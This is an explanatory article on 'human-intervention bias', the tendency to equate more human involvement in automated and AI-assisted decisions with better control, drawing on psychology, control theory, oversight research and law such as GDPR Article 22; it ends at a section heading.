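# Human-intervention bias: when more human involvement is mistaken for better control

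## What is human-intervention bias?

Human-intervention bias is the tendency to assume that a process is better controlled because people are more involved in it or have more access to it, without checking how this affects outcomes. It can arise in any process that could run with or without a person at some step, such as medical diagnosis, hiring or driving. The term is not an established one, but psychologists, economists, engineers and lawyers have studied parts of the pattern under other names.

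Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux give a simple example in *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers. Two modern, understaffed hospitals in the same town use an AI tool called DocBot to develop treatment plans. AutoMedica fully automates the plans, while at BetterTogether, doctors review DocBot's proposals and may change them. Which hospital would you trust more, and why?

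BetterTogether is the natural choice. The In-Mind article points to a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human takes part. But the description leaves out most of what a patient would need to justify that choice, including DocBot's error rate, whether the doctors can recognise a bad plan, and how long they get to look at it.

### Control, involvement and access

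Control is the capacity to make outcomes reliably follow a stated goal, and to stop or correct them when they do not. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who applied control theory to safety management, hold that successful control requires four things: a model of the system (some idea of what it will do next), observability (a way to see what state it is in), controllability (a way to move it into another state) and a preference function (a ranking of outcomes that gives the controller something to aim for). None of these requires a person to be present, which is why a thermostat can control the temperature of an empty room.

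Involvement is any role a person has in a process, whether or not it changes the result. Access is the technical ability or permission to view, change, start or stop a system. An outsider can easily see signs of both, such as a signature on a form or a red button on a wall. But they can only find out whether anyone has control by looking at what happens over many cases, especially the ones that go wrong.

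A person can be involved in a decision without having authority over it. If BetterTogether does not let its doctors alter DocBot's plans, the doctors have no control over the treatments, even though they are involved in every one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. On their account, an overseer can reduce risk only with real causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift) and intentions that fit the role. People seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its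 crash, than participants who had one. A patient who reads "reviewed by a doctor" cannot tell from those words whether the doctor could change the plan.

A person can also have the authority to intervene without the information needed to use it. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian while an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat, free to brake or steer at any moment. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timing from the accident report. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left. The driver got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a human reaction takes, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The example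 is imperfect because the driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and might have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. Even so, the car had registered an object for more than five seconds before it warned the one person who could act.

The remaining possibility is that a person has access but lacks skill. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes military commanders whose job is to decide when to use an autonomous weapon, but who overestimate what it can do because they have had too little training or experience with it. Such a commander can launch the weapon or hold it back, but doesn't have a sound understanding of how it will behave.

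### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe human involvement by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision, so DocBot's plan waits until a doctor signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and may step in. If DocBot worked this way, its plans would go straight to the ward while a doctor watched them on a screen. In AutoMedica, humans are out of the loop.

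People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Chiodo and colleagues apply "human in the loop" to any setup that builds a person into the running of a system, and show how much these setups vary. They model them using the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with whatever answer it gets. Here the program is the AI system and the oracle is the person, whom they do not assume to be right or even consistent.

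The classification depends on whether a question can make any difference. A question is a "real query" if the computation forks there into branches that do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The power to press an emergency stop does not count as one. The paper's example is a route planner working with a driver.

| Setup | Real queries | The route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the machine run or halt it | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
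| Endpoint action | One, at the very end; the answer is the output | Offers several routes (fastest, most fuel-efficient and so on), and the driver picks |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance | Starts from "I want to visit my sibling", asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and may end by suggesting the train or another day |

In mathematical terms, the machine under trivial monitoring computes a total function, meaning that the input alone determines the output, regardless of who is monitoring. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program consults its oracle once and then stops. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program may consult the oracle repeatedly and use each answer to choose its next question.

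A company could describe any of these as having a human in the loop, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which one it has built. Twenty yes-or-no questions that the designer fixed in advance are nearly equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options (about a million), even though they look like close collaboration. A machine could also ask an important question and then ignore or invert the answer. Chiodo and colleagues remark that it is easy to show that a human is present but much harder to verify how much the machine will actually require of that human.

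They favour involved interaction where it is feasible, because each real query gives the person a chance to bring in human values, catch a problem before the final output, and see what the machine is doing partway through. But they say that having a human in the loop is no panacea, and they list what can go wrong, including fatigue, biases that accumulate over many decision points, and the mistake of counting interactions instead of judging their quality. Responsibility also gets harder to assign, because a long chain of exchanges makes it difficult to tell which step caused a failure.

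Their case for more involvement is theoretical and has a gap. A real query guarantees that the person's answer can change the output, but not that the change will be for the better. More real queries therefore give a person more influence, but whether they also give more control depends on how good the answers are.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach control from moral philosophy. Campaigners and diplomats in the debate on autonomous weapons were demanding "meaningful human control", and many states agreed, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue that a human's presence is not enough for control, because someone whose only task is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop but has no say in anything that matters.

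They find a better account in the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked what makes people responsible for their own actions. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the agent's own. Extending this answer to machines gives two necessary conditions.

The first is tracking, which requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. This means that if the facts or the relevant people's reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. One image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies fails this test. It did well on its photographs by responding to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. *Realising Meaningful Human Control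 Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic engineering theories of control, which concern the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking is mainly about whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons and goals.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold that person accountable for what it does. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon's capabilities. Several people are involved and none is careless by their own standards, but the condition fails because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

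On this account, adding a person may not improve control, and a system may be under human control with nobody nearby. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving vehicle that cannot safely deal with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. The lane would improve control without adding a driver.

The account has weak points. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons, once weighed against each other, do not always favour a single course of action, which leaves it unclear what a system should do to track them. He also finds it unclear whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it typically behaves or requires expert knowledge of its inner logic. And meaningful human control does not ensure a good result, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. For example,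 a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

### Belief and preference

Someone who picks BetterTogether may believe that more human involvement gives better outcomes, or may prefer that a person decide.

The belief can be false. The In-Mind article supposes that DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and human doctors 80%, and asks how often the doctors can tell DocBot's right outputs from its wrong ones. Whether their review helps depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the harmful override rate is the share of its right outputs that a reviewer makes wrong. At 90% accuracy, DocBot misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients. In an example with invented figures for the doctors, if they correct half of those errors but spoil one in ten of the 90 correct diagnoses, they remove 5 mistakes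 and add 9. BetterTogether then ends up with 14 wrong diagnoses, compared with AutoMedica's 10. If they spoil only one in thirty, they add 3, and BetterTogether ends up with 8. Doctors review the plans in both cases, so knowing that they do isn't enough to tell whether the review helps.

Error rates can't show that a preference for human involvement is mistaken. A patient may want someone who can explain the diagnosis, someone to argue with, or someone to hold accountable if things go badly, and In-Mind lists all of these among the reasons people respond well to a human in the process. A patient who knows that the doctor's review makes the diagnosis somewhat less accurate isn't making an error by still wanting it, because they are knowingly trading some accuracy for something else they value.

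In practice, preferences and beliefs are hard to separate, because many preferences depend on beliefs. A patient may want a doctor involved so that someone can explain DocBot's decision or be persuaded to change it. Both wishes are reasonable, but the patient won't get an explanation if DocBot's reasoning is opaque to the doctor too, and persuading the doctor won't help if the hospital forbids changes.

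People show human-intervention bias when they believe that human involvement makes care safer, regardless of evidence about outcomes. The belief alone isn't a bias, and someone who knows nothing about either hospital can reasonably guess that a doctor's review will help. But suppose both hospitals publish their results for several thousand comparable patients, and AutoMedica's are better. A patient who still thinks BetterTogether is safer, only because a doctor looks at every plan, shows the bias. So does a health ministry that requires a doctor's sign-off to reduce errors but never counts the errors. The same standard applies to someone who is sure that doctors only get in DocBot's way but hasn't looked at the results.

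### Neighbouring terms

Human-intervention bias overlaps with three better-known concepts. The illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer named, is the tendency to overestimate one's own influence over events such as the fall of dice. Human-intervention bias also includes trust in other people's involvement, and in involvement that does change the result. Action bias is a preference for doing something over doing nothing, even with no sign that it will help, whereas human-intervention bias can also apply to a supervisor who only watches. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would welcome from a person. Someone with human-intervention bias may accept the algorithm as long as a person signs off on it.

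*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It is an error by the person using or checking the machine, whereas human-intervention bias is an error by whoever trusts the check. Both can occur in the same hospital if the patient relies on the plan because a doctor approved it, and the doctor approved it because DocBot is usually right.

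## Why does having a hand on a decision feel like control?

The patient who trusts BetterTogether relies on someone else's involvement. Psychologists began with a simpler case, in which people take part themselves and feel surer of the result. For example, air enriched with carbon dioxide can make patients with panic disorder very anxious. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reports that patients had milder symptoms if they had a dial that they believed could lower the carbon dioxide, even though the dial did nothing.

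### Langer's lottery tickets

The illusion of control became known through Ellen Langer's experiments with games of chance. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) predicted that people would become overconfident in a game of chance if it shared features with games of skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

In her best-known experiment, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their own cards, and the experimenter gave another 26 people cards that matched the ones the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

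A selling price doesn't measure how likely someone thinks they are to win, so these prices don't establish the usual interpretation that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the choosers may have liked their football player more, or feared regretting the sale if the ticket won. Owning a ticket may also have raised the prices, since even the people who had no choice wanted almost twice what they had paid.

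Klusowski and colleagues measured the belief more directly, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, some participants chose a lottery number, a colour on a roulette wheel or one of several identical-looking chocolates, and others got theirs at random. The choosers did not feel more likely to win, nor did they bet more money or expect a nicer chocolate. A later experiment showed that bets could reveal a difference when there was one. When the numbers had different odds, so that choosing well helped, choosers bet 25 cents on average and the others 20. When the odds were all the same, both groups bet 18 cents.

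When participants estimated the chance that a prize was in their box, choosers did give higher estimates than non-choosers. With three boxes, the averages were 35.6% and 32.1%. Most people gave the correct odds, so the gap came from a minority who thought some boxes were more likely than others to hold the prize. Suppose a few participants believe from the start that the middle box is the best. If they can choose, they take it and rate their own box highly. If a computer assigns the boxes, most of them get a different one and rate it lower. The choosers then look more confident as a group, although choosing hasn't changed anyone's mind. Klusowski and colleagues compared estimates from before and after the choice in their last two experiments, and the results supported this explanation.

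Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they do not think this refutes Langer's idea. Real lottery players pick family birthdays, or avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already believe some numbers are better than others. Choice was also only one of Langer's four features. To test another, involvement, she had participants learn their three lottery numbers either one at a time over several days or all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Those who had learned their numbers gradually were more confident that their original ticket would win, and 64% of them kept it, compared with 32% of the others.

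This result is closer to human-intervention bias than the football card result is. Learning the numbers slowly could not affect the draw, yet people who did so were more confident and made a worse decision. However, Clark and Wohl note that a team in Quebec under Robert Ladouceur struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting with coins and dice. The evidence that choice alone creates a false belief is now weak, and the evidence on involvement is suggestive but old.

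### The price of keeping a decision

People may also want to keep a decision without expecting to make it any better. Economists call what people will give up to do this a control premium. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and asked them how likely each bet was to pay off. If participants had only wanted to earn the most, by their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings to keep control.

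Suppose a correct answer pays $20, and a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner has a 65% chance. A bet on herself is worth $12 on average, and a bet on her partner is worth $13. If she still bets on herself, she sacrifices about 8% of what she could expect to earn. She knows the other bet is better, so her choice reflects a preference for betting on herself, not a mistake about the odds.

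People may also choose control because they misjudge the odds. In a 2012 working version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose control than ideal bettors, who would judge everyone's chances accurately and try to earn the most. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34% of it could only come from the control premium. The same choice can therefore reflect both a mistaken belief and a preference for control, and an observer who sees only the bet can't distinguish the two.

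Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found a similar reluctance in an experiment on authority. Participants often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it to someone else. Researchers in such studies attribute to a preference for control whatever behavior other explanations don't account for, so errors in measuring people's beliefs can look like that preference. Owens and colleagues reduce this problem by asking people for their beliefs directly, though the probabilities people state may be rough.

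Quiz participants who paid for control spent their own money, but when a doctor insists on having the final say for the same reason, the patient bears the loss.

### Algorithms that people may adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who could choose whether to rely on a good algorithm. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it. This was an error if they wanted accurate forecasts, because the algorithm still outperformed people. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly.

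Letting people adjust an algorithm's output may be worthwhile even if their adjustments do some harm, as long as they would do more harm by rejecting the algorithm altogether. But it may also leave them thinking they have improved a result when they have made it worse.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova looked at both effects in an experiment summarised in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on the Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a maths test. They could get help from either a statistical model or other people's estimates. Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates that closely matched the model's. The students did not know this, but they knew that both sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

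When the students had to delegate the decision completely, they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust its recommendation, this rose by 7 percentage points, and they reported more confidence in their predictions. However, their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students helped least when the algorithm was badly wrong, which is when a human monitor is most useful. They were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust one with a large error, they tended to change it by less.

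A likely reason is that the large errors came from people whose profiles were misleading. The model would underestimate someone with a weak-looking profile who did very well in the test, but so would a student reading the same profile. The student could correct the error only with information that the model lacked.

The students' extra confidence was misplaced, so this is one of the clearer cases of people misjudging their own involvement. But the experiment doesn't show that the right to adjust is bad overall. Because the algorithm and the human estimates were equally accurate, getting more students to use the algorithm could not improve the predictions, and the experiment could only show the accuracy lost through adjustments. If the algorithm had been much better than the human estimates, the wider use might have made up for that loss. The students also had no special knowledge of the people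 in the profiles, whereas a doctor may have examined the patient.

The 66% figure also shows that people don't always prefer human judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported "algorithm appreciation", a tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the conflict between this result and algorithm aversion to differences between tasks, since people rely less on algorithms when they see a task as subjective. Algorithm appreciation is compatible with human-intervention bias. The ETH students liked the algorithm, and liked it more when they could change its output. They also adjusted its recommendations less often than the nearly identical human ones, which Sele and Chugunova connect with automation bias.

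Being able to control a machine can also make it seem better even when its performance is the same. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, had 116 people play a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs cook and deliver soup together, with an AI as the second chef. In some rounds, players could change settings that encouraged or discouraged two of the AI's actions, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In others, they could see the settings but not change them, or could not see them at all.

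After allowing for differences in score, McDonald and Gonzalez found that players rated the controllable partner as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with visible but fixed settings. Players did not find it more predictable. When they could choose a partner for a final round, they were most likely to pick the controllable one.

Players' higher enjoyment is a preference, so it can't be mistaken. The effectiveness ratings look more like an error, since the score was the same, although some players may have counted following instructions as part of being an effective teammate. Players also didn't always use their control well. In three of the five kitchens, they favoured encouraging one behaviour and discouraging the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. They earned a bonus for each dish, so a worse setting could cost them money. McDonald and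 Gonzalez suggest that players were giving up some performance for a more predictable partner, but players may not have known which settings were best after only a few rounds.

### Why another person's oversight reassures

Hospital patients can't adjust DocBot's plan, so these experiments don't explain why a doctor's review would reassure them. In-Mind gathers several reasons from other research. People expect a human overseer to prevent harmful outcomes. They also tend to think humans are better at dealing with people, making subjective judgements, showing empathy and considering individual circumstances. A patient with an unusual medical history may worry that DocBot will treat her as an average case, and hope that a doctor will notice the difference.

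A hospital could test some of these expectations. It could measure what share of errors the doctors catch, and check whether patients with unusual histories do better after a review. In-Mind reports that human involvement tends to lower the accuracy of AI-based decisions, so the expectation that people will correct errors is often too optimistic.

Empathy is harder to classify. A patient may believe, perhaps wrongly, that an empathetic doctor will choose a better treatment, or may simply want to hear bad news from someone who understands what it means. That wish doesn't depend on DocBot's accuracy.

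Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave participants identical medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor working with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even together with a doctor. The lower rating for reliability isn't necessarily a mistake, since a layperson who can't assess the advice itself may reasonably use its source as a clue. But the result shows a limit to how much human oversight reassures people, because they trusted advice from a doctor working with an AI less than advice from a doctor alone.

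People may also want someone they can persuade. According to In-Mind, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) studied why people prefer a human rather than an algorithm to review an algorithm's decision, and found that people think a human is easier to communicate with and may change their mind. This is a good reason to want a human reviewer for one's own case, but a weaker reason to expect better decisions overall, because a reviewer who is open to persuasion may also be persuaded by someone who argues well for the wrong result.

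The wish for someone to blame can also make human involvement feel like control. If a treatment goes wrong, the patient can demand an answer from the doctor who approved it. But the approval makes the treatment safer only if the possibility of blame leads the doctor to check more carefully and the doctor can find the error.

Sometimes the human role may serve only to make the process feel familiar. In-Mind compares this to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone. The picture has no part in the payment, but it makes a new technology look like something people already know how to use.

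### Judging machines by what people find hard

Most people have little experience of what a particular AI system does well, so they have to guess, and one way is to judge it as they would a person. If an adult can't add two small numbers, it is sensible to assume that they can't do calculus either. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls the same inference about a machine "human projection". People who do this expect an AI to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. They treat failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general, and success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is good.

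Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the easy ones. Its success had no relation to how hard people found the problems. The model was already old by the time of the paper, so the result is weak evidence of what newer models can do in maths.

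Participants then predicted whether a randomly chosen person, or ChatGPT, would solve a given problem. They could revise their prediction after seeing how the person or ChatGPT had done on another problem. As problems got harder, predictions of success fell steeply for people and about half as steeply for ChatGPT, though for ChatGPT they should hardly have fallen at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

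The next experiment tested whether experience would correct this. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or to the AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours, and the success rates were very different.

| Type of problem | Human success | AI success | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% | Human |
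| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% | AI |

At the end, participants chose a human or the AI for ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to split the work between them, which would average about 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using only the AI would average 13.2, and using only humans about 10.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name for one group of participants and had it type out its answers like a chatbot. In this group, 55% split the work correctly and 34% gave everything to the AI. For the other group, they presented the AI as a neutral "black box", and 73% split the work correctly while 15% gave everything to the AI. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The humanlike AI probably encouraged people to apply what they know about humans, since someone who is much better than you at hard problems is normally better at easy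 ones too.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed parents and expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some answers were closer to the point than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best baby food are equally useless, but the baby food advice is much stranger because it has nothing to do with car seats.

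Parents who saw the chatbot, Dewey, make the stranger mistakes lost more trust in it. 39% of them then chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes. Very few parents in either group went on to use Dewey, but those who saw the stranger mistakes were again less likely to (1.3% against 3.3%). Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful. An answer about baby food would be a sign of serious confusion in a human adviser, but it was a much weaker sign of how good Dewey's next answer would be.

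These experiments measured trust and use, not the demand for human oversight, but projection could easily add to that demand. Someone who sees DocBot make a mistake that no medical student would make may conclude that a doctor should check all of its work, including the difficult diagnoses on which it does better than doctors. They may also expect the checking to be easy, because the mistake that alarmed them was obvious. Projection can also lead to too little human involvement, as it did when participants saw the AI solve hard maths problems and then gave it the easy ones as well.

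Of the causes discussed so far, projection has the most direct evidence of a mistaken belief, because Dreyfuss and Raux could compare what people expected the AI to do with what it did.

### Attitudes since the spread of generative AI

In Switzerland, growing familiarity with AI seems at first to have made people want more human control. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers 1,514 people gave in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, with those 1,488 people gave to the same questions in the summer of 2023. Both surveys used quotas for age, gender and language region.

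The surveys covered seven kinds of decision and four ways of making them: by a human alone, by a human with help from an AI, by an AI with a human able to intervene, or by an AI alone. Support for a human deciding alone rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision.

A comparison of two dates can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and news coverage and political debate about AI also grew a great deal in these years. The percentages also can't show that anyone was mistaken. A respondent might have thought that humans decide better, or might have wanted a human to decide regardless of who decides better.

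Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults in more detail between April and July 2026. All had used AI before, and most viewed it positively. Each participant considered one task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent working alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human-AI team. Adding a human to the AI raised trust to about the level of a human alone, unlike in the medical advice experiment. Participants saw only short descriptions of the tasks, with no information about how well the AI, the human or the team would perform.

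People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%. Full automation was most popular for communication (25%) and least popular for mental health and emotional support (10%). People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling tended to want less of it, a preference about how to live that a more accurate AI would not remove.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should work. Many wanted help or collaboration, but people explicitly asked for a human to review, approve or override the AI's actions in only 8.8% of the usable answers. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. Most others did not mention such a check unprompted, so a general wish for human involvement may not come with a clear idea of what the human should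 do.

Even people who trust an AI usually want to keep some control over it. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, studied 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer scientists. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after someone held a blanket. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject its help, use it but check the output themselves, or delegate the task fully.

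The students gave a trust rating of 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials. In 172 of these (79.3%), they still kept control, usually by choosing to check the output. Even at the highest trust rating, they chose to check the output in 37 trials and to delegate fully in only 27.

This is not good evidence of a bias. A student can trust an AI a great deal and still expect it to be wrong sometimes, and a check takes little effort for a short video. Some students had also seen answers with deliberate errors. The choice was hypothetical too, so nobody had to do the checking they said they would do. The study does show that trusting a system is different from wanting to hand over control to it.

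Still, when a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about fifteen times as high. Those odds also rose by about 22% from one task to the next, although trust showed no upward trend. The students may have been getting used to the system or getting tired.

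## Why do institutions insist on a human in the loop?

Unlike a patient, a hospital can benefit from a doctor's review of DocBot's treatment plans even if the review never changes a treatment. The hospital can show inspectors a signature on every plan, which is much easier than showing how many errors the doctors caught. It can tell patients that a doctor checks the AI's work, and if a plan goes wrong, it can point to the doctor who approved it. The doctor's role may also exempt DocBot from rules for fully automated systems.

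Institutions also keep a person involved because some older laws assume that a person will do the job. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to two international conventions that require every road vehicle to have a driver, and to the rule that only certain professionals may write prescriptions. If an AI recommends a drug, a human must therefore still prescribe it, although nobody had AI in mind when they wrote the rule.

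*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a dilemma that governments also face. People expect a judge or a welfare officer to apply the same rules to everyone, but also to consider individual circumstances. Using an algorithm for consistency and letting a person override it for flexibility seems to meet both expectations.

### Escaping a rule by adding a person

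Crootof and colleagues use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for keeping a human in the loop to avoid more expensive regulation. Their clearest example is medical software in the United States. A company that wants to sell a medical device usually has to go through a slow and costly process at the Food and Drug Administration. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets software that advises a health professional skip this process if the professional can review the basis for its advice. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, the team worked with officials to make sure it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

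The exemption gives developers a financial reason to include a clinician, whether or not the clinician catches any errors. This doesn't show that Sepsis Watch was unsafe or that Duke's clinicians were there for appearances. Crootof and colleagues also note that the exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to do, even if the software could work well without one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, creates a similar incentive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent, but even these require safeguards, such as a right to ask for human intervention.

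Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications automatically. Article 22 applies, so the bank has to fit one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards. The bank then hires someone who looks at each decision for a few seconds and always clicks "confirm". Applicants get the same answers as before, but the bank can now argue that its decisions are no longer *solely* automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply.

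Lawyers disagree about whether this argument works. Crootof and two colleagues explain that some scholars read "solely" literally, so even nominal human involvement would be enough. Others, including one of the three, follow official guidance that only meaningful involvement counts. A group of European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that a decision can still fall under Article 22 after a human has "rubberstamped" it. On this reading, the bank's new employee makes no legal difference.

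The EU's highest court has since weakened the bank's argument, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that the court asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on an earlier automated one. If it did, Article 22 can apply even if the person making the final decision had real power to decide otherwise. Giving an employee a "reject" button that she never uses would therefore not be enough for the bank to avoid Article 22.

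Still, a nominal reviewer may help the bank in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a human made a decision. A rejected applicant who receives a letter with someone's name on it cannot tell how long that person looked at the application.

One way to tell a real review from a rubber stamp is to check how often the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm. Green reports that some official guidance uses this test, and says a decision should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But the test measures how involved reviewers are, not whether their involvement helps. Since DocBot misdiagnoses only 10 of 100 patients, doctors who change 20 diagnoses to show their independence must change at least 10 correct ones.

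In the United States, involving a person can also make a decision easier to defend in court. Most successful lawsuits against government algorithms have challenged the procedure behind a decision, and Crootof and colleagues argue that such a challenge is harder to win if a person took part in the decision.

### Who takes the blame

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this comparison to cases in which people hold someone responsible for the behaviour of a system that person could barely control. A moral crumple zone, however, protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by the ethnography organisation EPIC.

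The law can reward companies for keeping a human in the loop. If an algorithm suggests a wrong diagnosis and a physician accepts it, American courts are currently more likely to hold the physician liable than the developer, although Crootof and colleagues describe the law as uncertain. A developer can therefore reduce its own risk by leaving the final diagnosis to a physician. IDx-DR, one of the few systems that make a diagnosis without a clinician, carries medical malpractice insurance because no physician takes on that risk. Leaving the decision to a physician can protect the developer even if the physician is bad at catching errors, as long as the physician has enough nominal control to look responsible.

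Boeing's 737 Max is a good example of misplaced blame. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, an automated system that could push the nose of the plane down. They also found that Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about MCAS, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it properly and the pilots lacked the knowledge they needed to deal with it.

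A wrongful arrest in Detroit is less clear-cut. Police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, in what Green calls the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he objects that the chief and the companies escaped responsibility for the more important decision to use the technology. It had low accuracy on Black faces, and they chose to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A careful detective might have prevented this arrest, but had no say in whether the department used the system.

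### Green's case against oversight policies

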